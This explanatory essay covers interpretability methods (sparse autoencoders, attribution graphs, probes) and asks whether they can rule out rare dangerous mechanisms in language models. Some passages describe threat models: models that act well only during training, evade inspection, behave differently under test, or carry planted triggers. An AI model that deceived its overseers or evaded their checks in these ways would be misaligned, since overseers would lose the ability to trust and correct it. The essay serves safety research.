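# Interpretability for explaining common model behaviour and for ruling out rare dangerous mechanisms

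## What separates explaining a model's usual behaviour from ruling out a rare one?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained AI models. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants (the parameters, or weights) come from an automatic training process. Engineers design this process and can read every weight, but the weights come with no explanation. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse engineer the network by breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses.

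*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. These two aims require very different amounts of knowledge. Stopping a chatbot from getting dates wrong is a practical goal that requires explaining one behaviour anyone can observe. By contrast, showing that the same chatbot will never sabotage its user's work, on any input, requires something close to an account of the whole model.

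### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called activations. Researchers can record all of these activations and overwrite any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. But the activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron (an individual entry in some of these lists) rarely means one thing. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

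A better unit is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally, such as Arabic script or sarcasm. Researchers usually picture a token's list of activations as an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation, where each feature has its own direction. In this picture, the arrow is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

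A space with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions, so one might expect it to hold two features. It can hold more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Training pushes $x'$ towards $x$. When there are five features and two dimensions, and the features are active nearly all the time, the network keeps the two most important features and drops the other three. When the five are equally important and each is active on only 5% of inputs, the network stores all five, with their directions pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions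 is called superposition, and it makes the features' directions overlap somewhat.

This arrangement can cause errors when features are active together. If the arrows have length 1, those pointing to neighbouring corners overlap by 0.31 and those pointing to corners further apart by −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, reading along its own direction gives 1, along its two neighbours 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s, leaving only feature 1 (the network lengthens its arrows to make up for the strength lost to the offset). When features 1 and 3 are both active, their arrows partly cancel and the sum points at the corner between them. The readings are then 0.19 for each of the two active features and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of cross-talk interference. At 5%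 activity, two or more of the five features coincide on only about 2% of inputs, so the network can tolerate the mistakes. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would coincide on 81% of inputs.

So superposition suits rare features, but only up to a point. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer than the rest, the network gave it less room, and past a threshold stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs. Large language models clearly do represent some very rare features. The researchers note that these models know about modestly famous people, including the researchers themselves, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of the geometry seen in the small network carries over to real ones.

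### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a layer stores its features this way, they have to be inferred from its activations. Two numbers can often determine five unknowns if most of the five are zero, though not in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore treats the search as sparse dictionary learning, an older mathematical problem in which the goal is to find a set of directions such that any given activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of them.

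A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that solves this approximately. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that March. The first step encodes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a long list of numbers $f_i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

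The second decodes the list into a reconstruction of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction. The full set of $F$ directions is the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. Many papers, this one among them, call the latents "features", which invites confusion, since a latent may or may not match a feature that the model itself uses. Training minimises

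$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x})\big], \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the $i$-th column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$. The first term, $R$, is the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalises activity, so that the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes $\ell_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every column to compensate, without becoming any sparser. The three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token.

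This objective uses reconstruction and sparsity as a proxy for recovering the model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features to compare against. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is an average over ordinary text, so a latent for something that occurs once in ten million tokens can lower that average only slightly, however important that thing is.

### One example against every case

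The claim that a particular mechanism causes a particular fault is an existence claim. A researcher can establish it by identifying the mechanism, intervening on it, and showing that the fault changes. In a small example from Templeton and colleagues, Claude was asked to forget a word and claimed that it had, which a model of its type cannot do. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one that fires on text about inner conflict. When they forced it to twice its maximum activation, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget it. A different latent, for openness and honesty, also led to an accurate answer. This experiment used only one prompt, and it shows a way to change the fault more than it fully explains the cause. But the result holds regardless of what the other million latents in that dictionary do, and finding the second latent did not undermine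 the evidence for the first.

"No mechanism in this model does X" is a claim about every mechanism in the model, so a single counterexample refutes it, and finding a million harmless mechanisms does not prove it while others remain unexamined.

Ordinary testing has the same asymmetry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong. A tester who reads 1,000 answers will see about ten failures. Suppose the same model also has a behaviour that 1 input in 100 million triggers. A million test inputs have only a 1% chance of triggering it, and the tester would need about 300 million for a 95% chance. A service that handles a billion requests a day would trigger it about ten times daily. If the behaviour never appears in a million tests, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3 in a million, a bound 300 times the true rate. These figures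 assume that the test inputs resemble the real ones. If someone planted the trigger, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rate during testing may be zero.

Testing every input is also impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. A model has far fewer parts, and an input can only act through them, so a researcher who could rule out danger in every part and every interaction between parts would have covered all inputs at once. This possibility draws people to interpretability for claims about all inputs, and in particular to enumerative safety, the proposal to list all of a model's features and use the list to show that dangerous mechanisms are absent.

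Clearing most of the parts is worth less than it sounds. Let $p$ be an auditor's initial probability that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and $u$ the chance that such a mechanism, if it exists, sits in the portion that the audit does not reach. Assume that the auditor would recognise it on sight. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p\,u}{p\,u + (1 - p)}$$

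Suppose $p$ is 10% and an audit covering 99% of the model finds nothing. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, $u$ is 1% and the probability drops to about 0.1%. If the mechanism has an even chance of lying in the part that the method misses, $u$ is 50% and the probability drops only to about 5%. The 99% figure doesn't determine $u$, and there is good reason to expect $u$ to be large, because a training objective averaged over the data favours common features and some mechanisms of concern are rare by nature.

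### Known problems, unknown problems and the worst case

In *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Chris Olah (2021) drew a related distinction between known and unknown safety problems. Developers can anticipate known problems or see them in the model's behaviour, so they can find them by testing and plausibly fix them with human feedback. Unknown problems are those nobody thought to test for. As an example of what looking inside a model can reveal, Olah cited CLIP, which matches images with text. Researchers studying its neurons found some for pregnancy, parental status and mental health, whereas work on bias tended to concentrate on race and gender. He noted that programmers catch unanticipated bugs largely because they can read the code, and he wanted auditors to be able to read networks in the same way.

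The distinction between known and unknown problems does not match neatly the distinction between common and rare ones. Deliberate deception is now well anticipated, but testing still handles it badly. Olah recognised this and raised the case of a model that behaves well during training because it understands the training set-up, then pursues other goals outside training.

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency explains a chosen piece of the model, such as whether neuron 8_10 is a cat detector. Worst-case transparency concerns the whole model, such as whether any neuron in it is a cat detector. The names refer to how much a statement covers, not how bad the outcome would be. Finding one cat detector is enough to answer the worst-case question yes, but answering no requires a complete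 search. For safety, people hope the answer is no. Hubinger's requirement is that "no part of the model is dangerous", which is stronger than finding that some particular part is safe.

Hubinger arranged the problems into eight levels, with best-case inspection at the bottom. He thought that level was the most tractable and that scale was almost the only obstacle to it, but he did not expect it to help alignment much directly. Deception might remain in the parts that researchers cannot read, or in the way readable parts combine, and a model that knew about such inspections could evade them with a policy as simple as rarely thinking about deception. One way to reach the higher levels is to explain every piece of a model and then check the worst-case property directly. He listed this as possible but expected other routes to be easier. At higher levels, a worst-case tool that works only on models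 that are not trying to evade it cannot show whether a given model is one of them.

### Three ways to count coverage

If the unexamined part of a model counts against a universal claim, its size matters. Coverage is the share of a model that an explanation accounts for, and researchers measure it in at least three ways.

The most direct measure of how much of a model someone understands is the fraction of its features they have found and correctly described. Where features line up with neurons, one can count neurons instead. Olah estimated that, by this count, about 30% of the image classifier InceptionV1, the best-understood network of 2021, was understood. Under superposition, the total number of features is unknown, and researchers dispute whether a definite number exists.

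Variance is easier. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the total spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, for an FVU of at most 35%.

The third count is how much of the model's computation is preserved when the explanation replaces the original. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) replaced one layer of a very small language model with its SAE reconstruction and kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token. They warned against relying on this figure because they expected a long tail in which each further gain takes more and more features. Olah's standard for full understanding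 is stricter. It requires a theory of what every neuron or feature does and, much as in a proof by induction, a check that the weights turn the features of one layer, as described, into those of the next.

A dictionary can explain most of a layer's variance while missing most of its features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 common features, each active on 1 token in 100, and a million rare ones, each active on 1 token in 10 million. All are equally strong when active, and their overlaps are small enough to ignore. A dictionary containing only the common features then explains 99% of the variance but has only 0.1% of the features. A score based on prediction would probably look about as good, because it also averages over ordinary text. Each rare feature accounts for about one hundred-millionth of the variance, so adding or removing one would not noticeably change the score, even if it were the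 one that mattered.

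## How much of a model must be understood to find and fix a common fault?

A dictionary that lacks nearly all of a layer's rare features can still be good enough for debugging. A common fault appears on ordinary inputs, so it usually involves features common enough for the dictionary to contain, and the debugger can ignore unrelated parts of the model. How much of the model must be understood depends on the fault and the tool. Two companion papers that Anthropic published in March 2025, one on a method and one on its results, give a worked example in a commercial model.

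### Building an attribution graph

An SAE identifies the features present at one layer but doesn't show how they affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing a model's computation from prompt to answer, one prompt at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output.

A language model alternates attention layers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between tokens, and the attention pattern shows how much each token draws from each earlier one. MLPs use neurons to process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream, a running total for each token, and add their results to it.

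The first step is to replace the MLPs with something easier to read. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its latents stand in for the MLP's computation. "Cross-layer" means that a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

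$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ lists how active each latent is, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ towards the real output at every layer, with a penalty that keeps most latents inactive. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLTs had 10 million latents for the small model and 30 million for Haiku.

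Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. On its own, this model often produces a different answer from the original, because small errors at one layer grow at the next. So for each prompt, the researchers build a local version that adds back the difference between each predicted MLP output and the real one. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations, at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The local version matches the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

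Freezing makes the influence of one latent on another linear. For a source latent $s$ and a target latent $t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source, $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from $s$ to $t$ that pass through no other latent, and $h_t$ is the input to the target before its threshold. Each latent's input is therefore a plain sum of contributions, which a researcher can sort by size. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes. An error node holds whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct at one place. It has edges going out and none coming in, so a trail that leads back to an error node ends there.

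Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes that contribute least to the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label each remaining latent by reading samples of text on which it is active, and manually group latents that play the same role.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until researchers test it. To do so, they raise or lower the activations of a group of latents in the original model and check whether the other latents and the answer change as the graph predicts. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents, Haiku answered Sacramento.

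### Why Haiku invented a paper

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to several of Haiku's behaviours, including a very common fault, inventing answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. A model that has to guess will naturally name something famous in the right field, but this does not explain why Haiku guessed for Karpathy and not for Batson.

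The researchers began with an easier pair of prompts. Haiku did not know the name Michael Batkin and declined to say which sport he plays, but it answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. In the Batkin graph, sports latents pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of latents the researchers labelled "can't answer" outweighed them. The "can't answer" group received direct input from latents that are active on almost any user's request, which suggests that Haiku declines by default. Latents for unfamiliar names also pushed towards declining. In the Jordan graph, latents for known people and for questions with known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group.

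A graph normally contains only active latents, and on the Jordan prompt the "can't answer" latents were silent or weak. The researchers knew to look for them because they had seen them on the Batkin prompt.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the team activated the known-answer latents on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they suppressed the same latents on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

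On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer latents were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. To illustrate with invented numbers how this could cause the fault, suppose the default input to the "can't answer" group is 6, and the group is inactive below 2. For Jordan, the known-answer latents subtract 5, which leaves 1, and Haiku answers correctly. For Batkin they subtract nothing, and it declines. For Karpathy they subtract 4.5, which leaves 1.5, so Haiku answers even though it lacks the answer. The model recognises the name, which activates some of the same latents that mark a known answer, and these switch off its default refusal.

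The team could both remove and induce the fault. Suppressing the known-answer latents strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt made Haiku decline to answer. Forcing them on for the Batson prompt, where none of them had been active, made it invent an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism, because activating the unfamiliar-name latents on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, and many interventions had to push latents far beyond their natural activity to work. Turning the known-answer latents down everywhere would not repair the fault, because the model would then hesitate about Michael Jordan too. But a developer could use the finding to train the model on questions that pair a familiar name with something the model does not know about that person.

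This explanation uses a handful of groups out of 30 million latents, and a better dictionary would refine it more than overturn it.

### Half the outputs and a quarter of the prompts

The two papers report several measures of how much the method captures. These measures apply to different models and inputs and are easy to confuse.

| What the researchers measured | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's | 18-layer model, on tokens it predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | 50% |
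| Reconstruction error of the largest CLT | 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error of the largest CLT | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens | One example graph | 0.61 |
| Share of the important nodes' inputs that come from something other than error nodes | The same graph | 0.80 |
| Prompts for which the graph gave "satisfying insight" | Claude 3.5 Haiku, by the researchers' own estimate | About a quarter |

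The 50% figure leaves out tokens that were too easy to be informative, so it would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, the two models disagree too often for a proof about the replacement model on every input to apply to the original. Someone debugging a fault does not need such a proof, because they use the local version, which gives the same answer as the original on the prompt in question. Its error nodes mark the parts of the computation that remain unexplained.

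Similarly, it matters little to debuggers that only a quarter of prompts give readable graphs, because they can choose their prompts. If each example of a fault had an independent one-in-four chance of giving a readable graph, ten examples would have a 94% chance of yielding at least one. Real examples are less independent, since a method that misses a fault on one prompt will probably miss it on the others. The main cause of such repeated misses is the frozen attention patterns, which the graphs don't explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a latent that is active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. They report that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

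A claim about every input depends on the prompts where the method fails, and these are not a random sample. In one of the team's examples, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt looked so unlike the CLT's training text. But an attacker trying to set off a hidden mechanism would also use strange text, and a planted trigger could be any string.

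Even when a graph has few error nodes, the replacement model may reach the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in the graph and the effect of switching off the first latent in the original model. They also made the same changes inside both models. One layer later the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. A correlation of 0.72 is good enough for a debugger to choose which few latents to test directly. An auditor who wants to rule out all the others would need the low rankings to be right as well.

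The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers studied two-digit addition, they checked each latent against all 10,000 possible problems and found that they had mislabelled several by relying only on text samples. They had thought one latent responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In another test, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single latent active on all twelve. Someone who edits one such latent to fix a fault may fix only some cases, but will find this out by running the others.

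Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the cases are a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. That bias is tolerable for explaining a fault that someone has already seen.

### When a simpler tool does better

A developer who already knows which concept to look for may not need an SAE dictionary. They can collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations on both, and fit a linear probe, a classifier that uses a single direction to separate the two groups. The developer learns almost nothing else about the model from the probe. If it works better than an SAE, then acting on a known concept requires even less understanding of the model than the attribution graphs suggest.

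Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran this comparison and published negative results for SAEs in March 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The training set contained about 4,000 examples, some harmful and some harmless. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with what it would normally refuse. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as counting its words. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

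The team scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Classifiers that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few interpretable latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Retraining the SAEs on some chat data closed only about half the gap.

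Some of the loss came from what the SAE discards. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by less than 0.003 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the retrained SAE. A reconstruction that looks almost lossless on familiar inputs can therefore lose much more on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts that the model uses. Because of this and parallel work, they lowered the priority of basic SAE research. They also pointed out that their comparison slightly disadvantaged SAEs, because an SAE latent had led them to fix a flaw in the data. An early version of the harmless data contained questions while the harmful data consisted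 entirely of instructions, and the team noticed because one of the best-performing latents seemed to respond to question marks. Without the fix, the linear probe would presumably have learned the punctuation as well and done worse on the unfamiliar set.

One task cannot settle whether SAEs are useful. At about the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data and measured its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE-based probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score dropped slightly. When examples were few, classes were lopsided or labels were wrong, adding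 SAE probes did not meaningfully improve scores either.

In a direct comparison, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to explain why earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs. That work had combined information from all of a prompt's tokens, not just the last one. When Kantamneni's team did the same on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. But the baseline probes were still reading only the last token, and when they could combine tokens too, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

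They also found that a latent with a sensible label can fail. One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC on French translations of those sentences was 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the text it was based on, but someone relying on it to catch every mention of living rooms would have missed the French ones.

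Kantamneni and colleagues did not judge SAEs in general by this result. They noted that even a perfect list of the model's true features might help only slightly with classification, so a poor result on this task doesn't show that the dictionary is wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations.

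Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the reply most relevant to debugging in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They argue that the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts, whereas the strength of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is discovering unknown ones. In *Position*, the version for a 2026 conference, they are more cautious about known concepts, saying that SAEs "may be" less effective for these but are especially powerful for discovery.

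The negative studies themselves give some support for this. Nobody at DeepMind had thought to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation latent separated human from AI-written text because the AI texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. Another latent seemed to conflict with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models on 1,000 of its sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. The researchers later showed that ordinary logistic regression could expose both problems, but they had first found them through SAE latents, and a probe needs someone to choose a question and supply labels for it.

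Discovering an unknown concept is still an existence claim, so even an incomplete dictionary can support it.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

A developer can also trace a fault through the model's own neurons, without the dictionary. Researchers had mostly avoided this because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it works better than expected. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", even when another noun comes between subject and verb.

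They measured how well a small set of neurons, the circuit $C$, accounts for the behaviour. To do this they set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average value over a dataset, which removes what is specific to the sentence at hand, and looked at how far the model $M$ still preferred the right verb form:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}$$

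Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms, and $\varnothing$ means that every neuron is set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the whole preference. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else, which should give a value near 0 if the circuit is good.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. That is less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336). Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE latents for two reasons. They used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' activity together, and switching to the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a noisier method to estimate how much each part contributes. With a better method, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE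 latents.

Arora and colleagues also reproduced the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Small sets of neurons corresponded to individual steps, such as going from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

Neurons are the model's actual parts, so analysing them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. But the method for scoring each neuron's contribution freezes attention patterns, as the attribution graphs do, so it cannot explain why the model attends where it does. The 200 neurons also account only for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. They may do other things on other text, and the other 459,000 were irrelevant because the question was so narrow.

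### What a debugger can check

Each of these methods started from a behaviour that someone had already seen. The researchers knew which output to trace back from because the model had invented a paper by Karpathy. They also had examples to compare, and by contrasting Jordan with Batkin they found latents that a single graph would not have shown.

A developer can test a fix in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes up a paper for 30% of the little-known researchers it is asked about. After retraining, the developer asks about 300 such researchers. If the fix has cut the rate to 5%, the model will make up about 15 papers instead of 90. A few hundred questions about famous researchers will show whether the model has become too reluctant to answer. If the explanation behind the fix was wrong, the rate will stay high, and the developer will have lost some time.

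An auditor who wants to show that no input makes a model deliberately deceive its users has no example of that failure to trace back from and no pair of prompts to compare. They also can't look for a drop in the number of observed failures, because it was zero before the audit began. If their explanation of the model misses a mechanism for such deception, every test they can run will give the same result as if the mechanism did not exist.

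## If every feature could be listed, would that show that a model is safe?

If an auditor has no observed failure to trace back to its cause, they could instead examine a complete list of the model's features, an approach called enumerative safety. Nobody has such a list for a large model. Even with one, the auditor would need several further assumptions to conclude that the model is safe, and researchers dispute most of them.

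### From a list of features to a claim about every input

The proposal goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who explained in *Toy Models of Superposition* why they thought superposition mattered for safety. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term goals, restated it. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Safety requires claims about every input, such as "this model will never deliberately deceive its user".
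2. Machine learning normally provides averages over a distribution of inputs, and an average cannot establish a claim about every input.
3. On any input, the model produces its output through its features and the circuits that connect them. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out some computation.
4. Researchers can list all of the features.
5. With the full list, they can check that no circuit makes the model deceive its user deliberately.
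6. Therefore no input makes the model do so.

A model that never fails in tests may still fail on inputs that the tests never produce. A full list of the model's features would cover those inputs too, provided that the model uses the same features on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Elhage and colleagues describe such a list as a "universal quantifier" (the logician's term for "for every") over the basic units of the model's computation. They claim less than step 6, though, calling the list a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuit don't exist.

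Superposition makes it hard to list every feature, because researchers can't simply go through the neurons one by one. Elhage and colleagues described two main approaches, which they suggested could be combined. Developers could train models without superposition, for example by penalising activity in the hidden layer. This works in toy networks but makes them perform worse, and Elhage and colleagues expected a large drop in performance in real models, because superposition lets a model behave as if it were much bigger. Alternatively, researchers could find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, as SAEs attempt to do.

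The list has to hold on every input, whichever method produces it. In the toy networks, features that often occur together tended to get perpendicular directions, so a researcher might be able to understand a model on one narrow kind of text without separating out its other features. Elhage and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be enough for safety, which needs an account that holds on the full distribution and outside it.

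Olah called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought the research direction had a significant chance of not working. He thought it would require solving superposition and then scaling the analysis to very large models. The only thing he thought made the task slightly easier was that safety may concern only "deliberate" failures, but he said it was very unclear how to capture this.

### Why "no deception feature" is the wrong target

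*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes a simpler version of the argument, in which a model is safe if all its features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any feature is known to be harmful or has unknown behaviour. Every capable language model would fail this test, because a model that can flag a fraudulent email or summarise a spy novel has to represent deception somehow. If auditors found no deception feature in such a model, their list would most likely be incomplete.

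Elhage and colleagues write in a footnote that being able to say a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, which a full list would make easy, "isn't quite what we want". They expect any model that needs to represent the world to represent bad behaviour as well. They suggest instead a claim about how the model uses its features, for example that no deceptive-behaviour feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z.

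Templeton and colleagues took a similar view after finding latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. These latents influenced the model's output in ways that fitted their labels, but the researchers did not think the latents' existence alone should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They wanted to know when the latents are active, and thought a satisfactory analysis would probably involve the circuits they belong to.

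Elhage and colleagues do not specify X, Y and Z, and it is hard to choose them. They could include the circuits that write the reply to the user, but a deception feature should contribute to those when the user asks for a story about a liar. The claim would have to be narrower, perhaps that deception features never affect statements the model presents to the user as true. Researchers would then have to find out how the model separates such statements from fiction. There is also far more to check, because the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 580 trillion pairs. Most pairs probably have no important connection, but researchers would have to find the ones that do.

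### Does everything that matters have an entry?

A list can be complete only if everything that matters in the model's computation can appear on it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises this assumption:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's activations, each of the $M$ columns of $A$ is a feature's direction, and $z(x)$ gives the strength of each feature, with at most $K$ strengths above zero. If a model satisfied this equation, the columns of $A$ would be the list of features, which could be extremely long. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons if it stores them as directions that later layers read linearly.

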